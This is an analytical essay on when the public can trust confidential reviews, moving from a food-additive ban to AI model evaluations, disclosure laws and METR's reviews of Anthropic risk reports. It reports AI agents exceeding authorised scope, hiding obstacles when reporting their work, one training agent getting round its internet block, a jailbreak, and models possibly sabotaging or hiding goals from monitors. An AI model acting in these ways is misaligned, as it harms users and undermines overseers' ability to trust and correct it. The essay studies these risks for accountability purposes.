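Bruno gives a good reason to review an agency regularly instead of waiting for a scandal. Barry Coates, an American veteran, waited over a year for a colonoscopy that the veterans' health service should have given him much sooner. It found advanced cancer, and he later died of it. In 2014, news of such delays, and of a secret waiting list in Phoenix, led to several investigations. The head of the department left, Congress provided about $16 billion, and the public largely lost interest, but severe delays continued. Meanwhile, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was publishing broader reviews.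 It found, for example, that hospitals were carrying out fewer formal analyses of medical errors and other harmful events, even as the number of these events rose. Its auditors could discover this because they could obtain documents and watch officials at work.

The reviewer must also be free to say publicly that she disagrees. If she can only advise the director privately, the bakers can't tell whether she objected or approved. A statement such as "I have read the report and it doesn't support the ban" doesn't reveal any dose. In other fields, even a bare dissent may reveal more. If an enemy hears that the secret case for a war is weak, it learns something about how little the spies know.

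### Is this blind deference?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont would still ask whether the bakers are governing themselves if they simply accept what the reviewer tells them. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), she argues against political arrangements that require citizens to defer blindly, which she understands as deferring to people they cannot control. She doesn't object to voters following the advice of experts they have reason to trust, but she would presumably object if the bakers had to accept the verdict of a reviewer they couldn't challenge or replace.

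Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that control is a separate matter from blindness. He defines blind deference as doing or believing something just because somebody says so. A passenger on a sinking ship who follows the captain's orders isn't deferring blindly, because she has judged that someone needs to organise the evacuation and that the captain is the obvious person to do it. A patient who takes her doctor's advice has likewise judged that the doctor probably knows best. Most of what we know comes from other people, so Goodin cares whether we use our own judgement in deciding whom to rely on and how far.

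Goodin seems right to separate having good reasons to trust a reviewer from having control over one. A baker may have good reasons to trust a foreign regulator that she can't vote out. She may also have a vote over a committee she knows nothing about, and have to guess whether to trust it. A public reviewer with a published record, whom the legislature can dismiss, would give her both grounds for trust and some control. Without the record, the right to dismiss the reviewer would be of little use, because voters wouldn't know when to demand a dismissal.

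Goodin limits his argument to people who accept the reasons for deferring. It doesn't entitle anyone to demand deference from the rest. If a baker distrusts the reviewer, the agency can't claim that he has made her judgement his own.

One of Goodin's examples suggests that a panel of ordinary citizens could review the evidence. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, a group of citizens met to study and debate the question. Many arrived opposed to letting Parliament elect the president and changed their minds after hearing the arguments. Goodin thinks that someone at home who had started with the same opinion could reasonably conclude that she would have changed her mind too. A legislature could similarly swear a random panel of citizens to secrecy and show them the additive report. If the bakers on the panel started out furious about the ban and ended up supporting it,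 other bakers should take notice. Lafont objects that most members of such a panel may be nothing like you, and Goodin agrees that this is a reason not to defer to the panel's majority. The members who started with your opinion are a better guide. However, the panel would need help with the toxicology, and someone would have to choose who provides it.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. The bakers may trust the reviewer whether or not she is trustworthy, meaning honest, competent and reliable. O'Neill thinks it is a mistake to aim only for more trust, since people can trust a swindler. They need evidence they can judge for themselves, so that they can trust people who are trustworthy and refuse everyone else. If the agency wanted only trust, it could ask a popular television doctor to read the report.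 Perceived legitimacy would probably rise, but the public would know no more about whether the doctor could spot a badly designed trial. O'Neill also thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does.

### How much is a confirmation worth?

Earlier, a citizen who was unsure of the agency's motives expected it to ban 70 dangerous additives and 270 safe ones out of 1,000. She therefore concluded that a banned additive had about a 21% chance of being dangerous.

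Now suppose that an independent reviewer examines every ban. She confirms 90% of the bans on dangerous additives, or 63 bans, and mistakenly confirms 20% of the bans on safe ones, or 54. So 63 of the 117 confirmed bans are on dangerous additives. If the citizen hears that the reviewer has confirmed a ban, the citizen should raise her estimate of the chance that the additive is dangerous from 21% to about 54%.

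But the reviewer may be an old friend of the director and confirm everything the director says. If the citizen thinks this is as likely as not, she again has to average the two possibilities.

| What the citizen believes about the reviewer | Confirmed bans on dangerous additives | Confirmed bans on safe additives | Chance that an additive is dangerous if the reviewer confirms the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
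| She is independent and fairly accurate | 63 | 54 | about 54% |
| She confirms everything | 70 | 270 | about 21% |
| Either is equally likely | 66.5 | 162 | about 29% |

Most of the benefit is lost, even though the reviewer may be honest. She can recover it by publicly refusing to confirm a ban. A reviewer who confirms everything would never do that, so after one refusal the citizen can rule out the second row, and after the next confirmation she can put the chance that the additive is dangerous at 54%. A refusal is also strong evidence that the additive is not dangerous. An independent reviewer would reject 223 of the 340 bans, and only seven of those, about 3%, would be on dangerous additives.

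If a second reviewer of the same quality also confirms a ban, the chance of danger rises substantially, to about 84%.

These figures hold only if the reviewers and the agency err independently, meaning that a reviewer is no more likely to miss a mistake because the agency has made it. This may well be false. Suppose a contaminated sample makes a safe additive look poisonous. The agency bans the additive on the basis of the laboratory's figures, and the reviewer reads the same figures and agrees. If half of the agency's 270 mistaken bans come from faults like this, and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, she will confirm about 149 bans on safe additives instead of 54. A confirmation then raises the chance of danger only to about 30%. If all the mistaken bans come from shared faults, the chance stays at 21%, even if ten more reviewers read the same figures.

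Goodin thinks people who read the same newspapers can still be independent enough for political purposes if they judge what they read critically. That may be true of voters, but a reviewer who reads critically can still miss contamination that left no trace in the report. To find it, she needs the original samples or a laboratory that can make new ones. The European Commission was in a similar position in the Kadi case because it had read only the United Nations' summary.

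### What should people ask about a reviewer?

People who can't see the evidence can still ask five questions about the person who has seen it.

1. Can she get any document, sample or interview she asks for, and say publicly if the agency refuses?
2. Does she understand the evidence well enough to find mistakes in it?
3. Who chose her, who pays her, and who can dismiss her?
4. Can she publish her disagreement without the agency's permission?
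5. What happens to the decision if she disagrees?

The first four matter for belief. Without full access, the reviewer depends on whatever the agency selects for her. Bruno gives the example of police body cameras, which officers can often switch off and whose recordings the police keep. He wants investigators to have legal powers to obtain documents and question staff, but doesn't want a single authority to hold all of those powers.

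The legislature can test the reviewer's competence by giving her old reports, with the names removed, on additives whose effects scientists have since established. The results would also provide real figures to replace the invented 90% and 20%. Independence makes her less likely to confirm everything. She should also be independent of the manufacturer, which has a motive to pay for the opposite verdict.

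Freedom to publish dissent matters even when every reviewer is honest. Suppose the agency quietly consults three independent reviewers and announces only that one of them has confirmed the ban. At least one of the three will confirm almost any ban on a dangerous additive, but also about 49% of bans on safe ones. If the citizen knows that the agency works this way, the announcement should raise her confidence that the additive is dangerous to only about 35%. If she thinks it asked a single reviewer, she will wrongly raise it to 54%.

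The fifth question matters for legitimacy but not for belief. A retired professor with no power over anybody could raise the citizen's estimate as much as a judge with the same access and skill. But a director who can ignore every dissent still isn't accountable to anyone. The reviewer doesn't need a veto, which would make her a second regulator and raise the same questions about her authority. The law could instead make the ban lapse after a dissent unless the legislature votes to keep it.

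Legitimacy also depends on who appointed the reviewer and under what law. Suppose a chemist at a rival firm steals the report and reluctantly announces that the ban is justified. People would have good reason to believe her, but she wouldn't have given the agency any new right. An elected committee that didn't understand the report might have every right to approve the ban, but the bakers would learn almost nothing about the additive from its approval.

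Philosophers will disagree about how far the ban's legitimacy depends on people having reason to believe the reviewer. Under Lazar's publicity requirement, a reviewer whom nobody has reason to believe can't make the ban legitimate. But he says legitimacy comes in degrees, so a review that meets some of the conditions could still make the ban more legitimate. On Brinkmann's view, the ban can be legitimate even if the reviewer is hopeless and no outsider can tell. But he could agree that a good reviewer gives the bakers a reason to believe in the ban that they would otherwise lack.

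In a case like that of Anthony, the conscript, the reviewer may have no track record, so his trust would have to depend more on the reviewer's interests being opposed to the government's. The government could show the file to an opposition leader who had spoken against the war, and she could tell Parliament whether it had changed her mind. If it had, Anthony would have a much better reason to think the war was just. But if Parliament can no longer stop the war by then, the government can send him to fight whatever she says.

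## What is owed to the public when a decision rests on confidential AI evaluations?

An AI company deciding whether to release a new model is in much the same position as the food agency, except that the company is judging its own product. It designs many of the tests, runs them, and earns money if the model passes.

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers give the model a set of tasks, usually many times, and score what it does. For example, OpenAI built a test after AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers, in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

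A company can withhold any of four parts of an evaluation: the tasks or questions given to the model, the method, the raw results (transcripts and scores), and the conclusion the company draws from them. The method includes which version of the model the testers used, what tools and safeguards it had, how many attempts it made, and how they scored those attempts.

Some of these details can be published without harm, and readers need them to interpret the results. One is the number of attempts in a test, which would not help an attacker. If a model behaves well in all of 20 attempts, it could still misbehave up to about 14% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 attempts without misbehaviour, the limit is about 0.3%. A score of 0% therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts.

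### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done.

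Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission. The model had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* explains as a tendency to give up when a task became hard. The two findings may be related, since a model that gives up less often has more opportunities to act without permission.

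OpenAI made this decision itself, based on its own tests. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper didn't name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. These news reports give no scores either.

The public got a few quotations about the model that failed. OpenAI had disclosed much more about the model that passed, which it released on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the long safety document that accompanied the release, has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. It also covers tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the private evaluator Apollo Research.

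The missing scores also matter for judging later models. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". This behaviour sounds like one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. It may be much milder, but people can only judge that by comparing the new models' scores with GPT-6.1 Astra's.

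### The recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only a few partners could use. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on AI.

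According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had read a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described that report. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

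If that is right, the government recalled a product for something people could also do with products still on sale. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and is the main source for this account. Officials may also have feared that the technique would turn up something worse. It isn't foolish to stop a possible hacking tool first and study it afterwards.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World,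 *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Anthropic says researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The public has to rely on Anthropic, whose product the government was judging, for an account of that technical opinion.

AF, a British terrorism suspect, won the right to know the gist of the case against him. Anthropic had to work out the gist of the case it faced, which it could do because it had the model and could rerun the tests. Its customers could not do this because they had neither the report nor the model. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

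### What does each reason for secrecy cover?

Companies and governments give four main reasons for keeping evaluations confidential, and each covers some parts of a test better than others.

Evaluators have good reason to withhold questions about making a pathogen, and even better reason to withhold a model's correct answers, because publishing them could spread dangerous knowledge. That reason rarely applies to the conclusion. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found that an early variant, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused to help people evade biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the weakness without teaching anyone to exploit it. SecureBio published it two weeks after the release, when OpenAI had already fixed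 the problem. Announcing an unfixed weakness would show attackers where to look, so the same reason can justify delaying a conclusion.

Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four scales: how much capability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily someone can find them. Publishing a jailbreak would make it easier to find, but publishing its four scores would do much less harm and would let people see whether a government or company treats similar jailbreaks alike.

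Trade secrecy may justify withholding parts of the method that reveal how a company builds its models, and some transcripts, since competitors can train their own models on them. It doesn't justify withholding a conclusion about danger to other people. Similarly, a carmaker has to disclose that its brakes fail, even if their design is secret. In the *Eisai* case, commercial confidentiality did not even justify withholding a working spreadsheet from the drug company.

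When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model gave worse answers to users it detected doing advanced AI development, such as copying its abilities into a smaller model, and didn't tell them. The newsletter aicentral reports in *Grounded* that Anthropic had disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. Developers found the behaviour within hours, and within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to notify users. It kept the restriction, which suggests that the concealment wasn't essential.

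The third reason is that publication can spoil a test. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems, and its training data included the answers to half of the other 40. It will score 80. In a test of dangerous skills, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of conduct, publication can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that recognises the test may behave well only during it. This is a good reason to hide the questions still in use and perhaps some details of the method, but not the scores. Testers can also publish old questions once they have replaced them, as exam boards do.

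National security justifies withholding more than any other reason for confidentiality. A government tester may draw on classified knowledge of weapons, in which case publishing the test questions would reveal what the government knows. Sometimes even the conclusion is sensitive. If officials announced that a model could break into a certain kind of power station, they would also reveal that such stations are vulnerable.

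In the case of Fable 5, though, Anthropic told the public on the day of the order that the supposed jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Unless that disclosure was reckless, the government could have included the same detail in a private letter to the company.

### Does a private company owe the public an explanation?

Lazar expects people to object that his publicity requirement suits governments but not companies. He replies by distinguishing three ways a community can authorise power. A public authority acts in our name, using our resources, and we share responsibility for what it does. A company acts on our behalf when it does a job we could have given to a public authority, such as enforcing copyright online. Most companies act only by our leave: we tolerate their power, although they don't represent us.

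He thinks standards of legitimacy apply with much the same force to the first two. A company that acts with our permission must still be able to show that it has that permission, but the standards for how it uses its power may not apply.

The Commerce Department acted in the public's name when it recalled Fable 5, so on Lazar's view it owed an explanation to the American public, or at least to its representatives. OpenAI is harder to classify because selling access to a chatbot looks like ordinary business, done with the public's permission. But OpenAI also decides how much deception to tolerate in a model that will work on other people's computers, which is roughly the kind of decision the food agency makes about bread.

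Lazar would probably say that an AI developer acts on our behalf, since he includes companies that govern some part of life because the state can't or won't. But the state's absence doesn't seem enough to show this. A bicycle maker that tests its own brakes in a country without a transport ministry hasn't taken on the ministry's role. The argument is stronger where a law requires AI developers to set their own limits on catastrophic risk and keep to them, because the legislature has then given them part of the state's job.

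A simpler reason to think that developers owe the public something is that they have power over it. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects when they can't do the same to you. If a new model makes it easier to break into a hospital's computers, the developer has changed the hospital's prospects, and the hospital can do little to change the developer's.

The developer can't answer that its customers accepted the terms of service, because the hospital may not be a customer. Lazar makes a similar point about people who share data that reveals something about others who never agreed to it. He also thinks consent counts only if people have a reasonable alternative. A careless company that defended itself by saying its customers were free to choose a careful rival would be relying on precautions the rival had paid for.

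Every business exposes strangers to some risk. Bus companies don't publish their brake tests, but inspectors can look at them, and people know from long experience roughly how dangerous buses are. Nobody has that experience with a new AI model. So a developer that exposes strangers to a serious risk, whether or not it governs them, owes them its conclusion and the standard it applied, and it should let someone accountable to them check the confidential evidence.

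### Who pays for a mistake?

If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra and regretted it, the harm would have fallen on users whose agents did things the users hadn't asked for, and on outsiders whose systems those agents entered. Many of them would have struggled to complain, because a model that misreports its own work leaves a poor record of what happened.

If OpenAI was wrong to shelve the model, it has lost revenue and its customers have to wait for a better assistant, to which they had no right. Lazar allows that people owe no explanation for some decisions that are entirely their own, such as whom to give a present to. He has individuals in mind, but keeping a product off the market is at least closer to that kind of decision than selling it is.

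When a company says it shelved a model for safety reasons, the claim is also easier to believe because shelving a model costs the company money. But the company might also have had commercial reasons, such as the model being too expensive to run, and safety would be the more flattering explanation. A few quotations from its head of safety wouldn't help the public tell which reason led to the decision.

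A model that stays in the laboratory may still endanger people outside it. OpenAI says the risk of a model taking harmful actions without permission applies to internal development as well as release. On 20 September, an agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got round the block on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. So when a company shelves a model as unsafe, outsiders have good reason to ask whether its staff are still running it, and under what controls.

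A mistaken recall harms outsiders too. Programmers who used Fable 5 to find and repair flaws lost it for nearly three weeks, which also affected the people who depended on their repairs. But they at least had Anthropic to argue for them, since it also wanted the model back. If the government was wrong to lift the controls, the people harmed may never have heard of Fable 5, and nobody whose income depended on protecting them took part in the discussions. One would therefore expect officials to publish more evidence when they approve a model than when they recall it.

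### What regulators can see

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, to record their tests and results and show these records to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them by trying to make them misbehave. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Officials must protect any trade secrets they see.

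The public gets much less. The Act entitles it to a summary of the content used in training, but not to the test results. By signing a voluntary code of practice, OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to publish summaries of their safety reports when necessary to assess or reduce the gravest risks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summary must include the results and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may remove trade secrets or anything that would endanger public safety or national security, but they must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years. Californians can therefore debate whether the redactions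 are justified without seeing what was removed, much as Thompson recommended.

California's Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally. The public can't get these through a records request, and the office has no routine right to the raw results. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

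These laws are weakest for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra. The European Act mostly does not cover research and testing before a model reaches the market, and California requires the public report only when a model is released. Californian officials might learn something from the summaries of internal use, if OpenAI classes a tendency to exceed instructions as a catastrophic risk.

The US federal government relies largely on agreements with the companies. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards so they could run their own tests before release. It also called for binding rules that would apply equally to all leading developers.

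### What can a company prove without showing it?

Cryptography lets a company prove some things about a secret report. The simplest tool is a fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file of any length. Changing one comma in the report produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second report with the same fingerprint.

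OpenAI could have published the fingerprint of its GPT-6.1 Astra results in September. If it released the results in 2030, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that they hadn't changed. The Commerce Department could have done the same with the Amazon report.

If the secret is only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone can compute all 101 fingerprints and see which one matches. The company prevents this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint. A company could also write ten reports, publish a fingerprint of each, and later release only the most flattering report. It should therefore have to say in advance which tests it is running and publish one fingerprint for each test. Even then, a fingerprint can't show that the report was honest when the company wrote it.

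A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour, without telling him which is red. He holds them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You then tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and your chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

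A developer can use the same idea on a larger scale. It publishes fingerprints of the model and the test, then a mathematical proof that the model gets the stated score on that test. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or the questions, so the developer can prove the score without revealing trade secrets or spoiling the test.

Making such a proof takes far more computing than running the test, which is a serious obstacle with very large models. The proof is also harder to make when the model works for hours with outside software, or when human judges do the scoring. Customers would need a further proof that the model they are using is the one that was tested.

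None of this shows that the test measures the right thing. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and the score of 0% supports that. But according to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software that other people will install. Both findings can be true, because they come from different tests. Even if OpenAI had published a perfect proof of the 0% score, a customer still wouldn't have known which test was closer to the work she wanted Astra to do.

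## What have outside reviews of confidential AI evaluations achieved?

Someone who understands the tests and can read a company's files might be able to tell customers whether the company chose a sensible test, which a mathematical proof can't show. Since 2025, Anthropic has shown unpublished material to METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, and asked it to publish an opinion on Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's role is roughly that of the toxicologist whom the food agency might choose to read its file.

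### An answer that changed

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own against its developers' intentions and so contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The report examined nine ways this might happen, such as a model poisoning the data that will train its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It described the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic might take on later.

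According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft review by another Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions and asked it to confirm each one.

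One of these assumptions concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Testers read it to look for bad intentions, but a model may learn to leave them out if its training penalises it for writing them down. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

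METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen their employer's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the answers. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models. A developer could therefore probably have deceived METR if it had tried to.

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions as well. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had cut, whether its public reasons were good, whether the cuts fairly balanced the interests of the company and the public, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were small, and Anthropic had marked each one in the text. They covered such things as how it filters its training data, and METR found them reasonable. The only redacted material that mattered to METR's assessment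 was evidence about how far Anthropic's newer models differed from older ones, and Anthropic added a description of that evidence at METR's suggestion.

Readers of a redacted page can't tell whether the missing text is a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. After METR's review, they at least had an outsider's word that the redactions covered trade secrets and details that might help people misuse the models.

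METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic was overconfident about catching a model that had bad intentions and never wrote them down. In an earlier draft of its review, METR had raised six significant and 17 minor issues. The published review had three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime.

### Settled in private

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, was published in March 2026. It concerned a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a similar claim, that the risk of its misbehaviour leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. The reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version of its report, saw a draft internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

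METR checked the labels on Anthropic's five redactions. Anthropic had marked four as intellectual property, but METR found that one of these contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had made the fifth for public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned the company's own security. METR judged that publishing the five passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought the company could release part of one passage with little harm to itself.

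Private correspondence with Anthropic changed METR's review, though METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published what it said there. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and METR thought the report included too little about the results. Anthropic then told METR more, including that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the exercises and that people had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded its criticism from significant to minor and told readers why.

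In another case, readers learned less. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research, and METR objected that nobody had explained the change. Anthropic then explained it privately, and METR dropped the objection without publishing the explanation. Readers have only METR's word that the explanation resolved the objection, which makes that claim what Donahue calls a testifier-centered premise.

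Private information sometimes counted against Anthropic. The company admitted that one of its experiments had methodological problems, which made METR think others might have undetected problems. METR still agreed with the report's conclusion but was uncertain about one of the main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

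Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's criticisms, and METR wrote a second review that left out two significant and six minor issues. METR published both reviews and advised readers to use the first, which covered the report Anthropic originally sent.

### Sixteen colleagues

METR reached a harsher verdict in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published on 8 May 2026. It examined the claim that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. A model that could do scientists' work might speed up the creation of weapons or more powerful AI.

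Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research because it couldn't easily replace the company's own entry-level researchers. Anthropic treated AI research as an early sign of what the model could do in other fields. The model did too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR saw the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's later conversations with some respondents, an internal review, and some results of the company's checks for signs that AI progress was speeding up. Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any redactions. A report can omit a lot without redacting anything, and this one relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had only summarised. METR did not assess whether the company was right to leave the rest unpublished.

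The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a thousand. If all 16 employees had put it at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

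METR thought the survey's wording might also have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and the heading of the crucial table referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Earlier trials with programmers had led METR to doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

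Five of the 16 participants had at first given more alarming answers. Three thought the model would probably meet the threshold and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR warned that people may feel pressure to sound reassuring in such a conversation, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries.

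METR also learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had written in March that all five had changed their answers, and it found the mistake only when Anthropic told it more about the follow-up.

Another of METR's criticisms required only a careful reading of the public report. Anthropic had argued only that its model couldn't fully automate research. But research could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people just chose the direction.

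METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Relying on the original report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

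So METR thought that Anthropic's claim was true but that the company hadn't justified it to readers. Much of the evidence that ultimately supported the claim didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so it couldn't have justified the release.

The corrections that followed were small. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, then wrote two versions of its review. The updated version assumed Anthropic would make clear that one respondent had never directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. METR therefore removed one significant and one minor issue and listed both in an appendix. Its verdict stayed the same because neither correction made the survey better evidence. METR again recommended the original version.

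### Four companies at once

In these reviews, METR assessed an argument that Anthropic had written. For its first Frontier Risk Report, also published in May 2026, METR made its own assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they were using internally, gave it access to the chain of thought, and showed it unpublished information about how they control AI agents. METR asked whether such an agent might intentionally cause harm inside an AI company, and sorted its findings into means, motive and opportunity.

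METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide which unpublished evidence METR was allowed to disclose in the public report, but had no editorial control over the rest of that report.

That protects METR's conclusions, but control over the evidence can also affect what readers believe. Suppose the food agency lets its toxicologist write whatever he likes about the additive but mention only one of the five trials, the one that found harm. He can write that the ban is unjustified, but his readers will wonder why he thinks so.

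Readers can check whether METR's reasoning follows from the evidence it publishes, and can compare that evidence with what the companies publish elsewhere. But they can't rerun tests on a model that only the company has, see evidence that a company refused to release, or tell whether METR saw everything that mattered.

Studying four companies lets METR compare them. If three can answer a question and the fourth can't, METR has a reason to ask why. But all four took part voluntarily, and a developer with worse safeguards would have had more reason to stay away. Elon Musk's xAI, for instance, did not take part.

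### How well does METR do the job?

Someone who reviews confidential evidence on the public's behalf needs full access to it, the competence to understand it, independence, freedom to dissent in public, and some power over the outcome. METR met these conditions unevenly in its first three reviews.

METR got a good deal of access, and its questions produced information that Anthropic's public reports lacked. But it mostly had to ask Anthropic for material and rely on the answers, so Sagar's objection to legislative oversight applies here too. In May, for example, METR could judge the follow-up conversations with employees only from Anthropic's summaries.

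METR is clearly competent to judge claims about AI research. But Anthropic's argument depended on AI research being a good early sign of danger in other fields, and METR said it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate that. The biosecurity group SecureBio can cover part of the gap, and has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report.

METR has its own funding, which supports its independence. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it also needs companies to give it access to unreleased models, and a reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism.

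METR criticised Anthropic publicly in all three reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed publication in March and May, but did not. It had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

All three reviews concerned models that Anthropic had already released, and METR had no power to withdraw them. Opus 4.6 stayed on the market after METR found a safety argument inadequate. METR does evaluate some models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but the developer still decides whether to release them.

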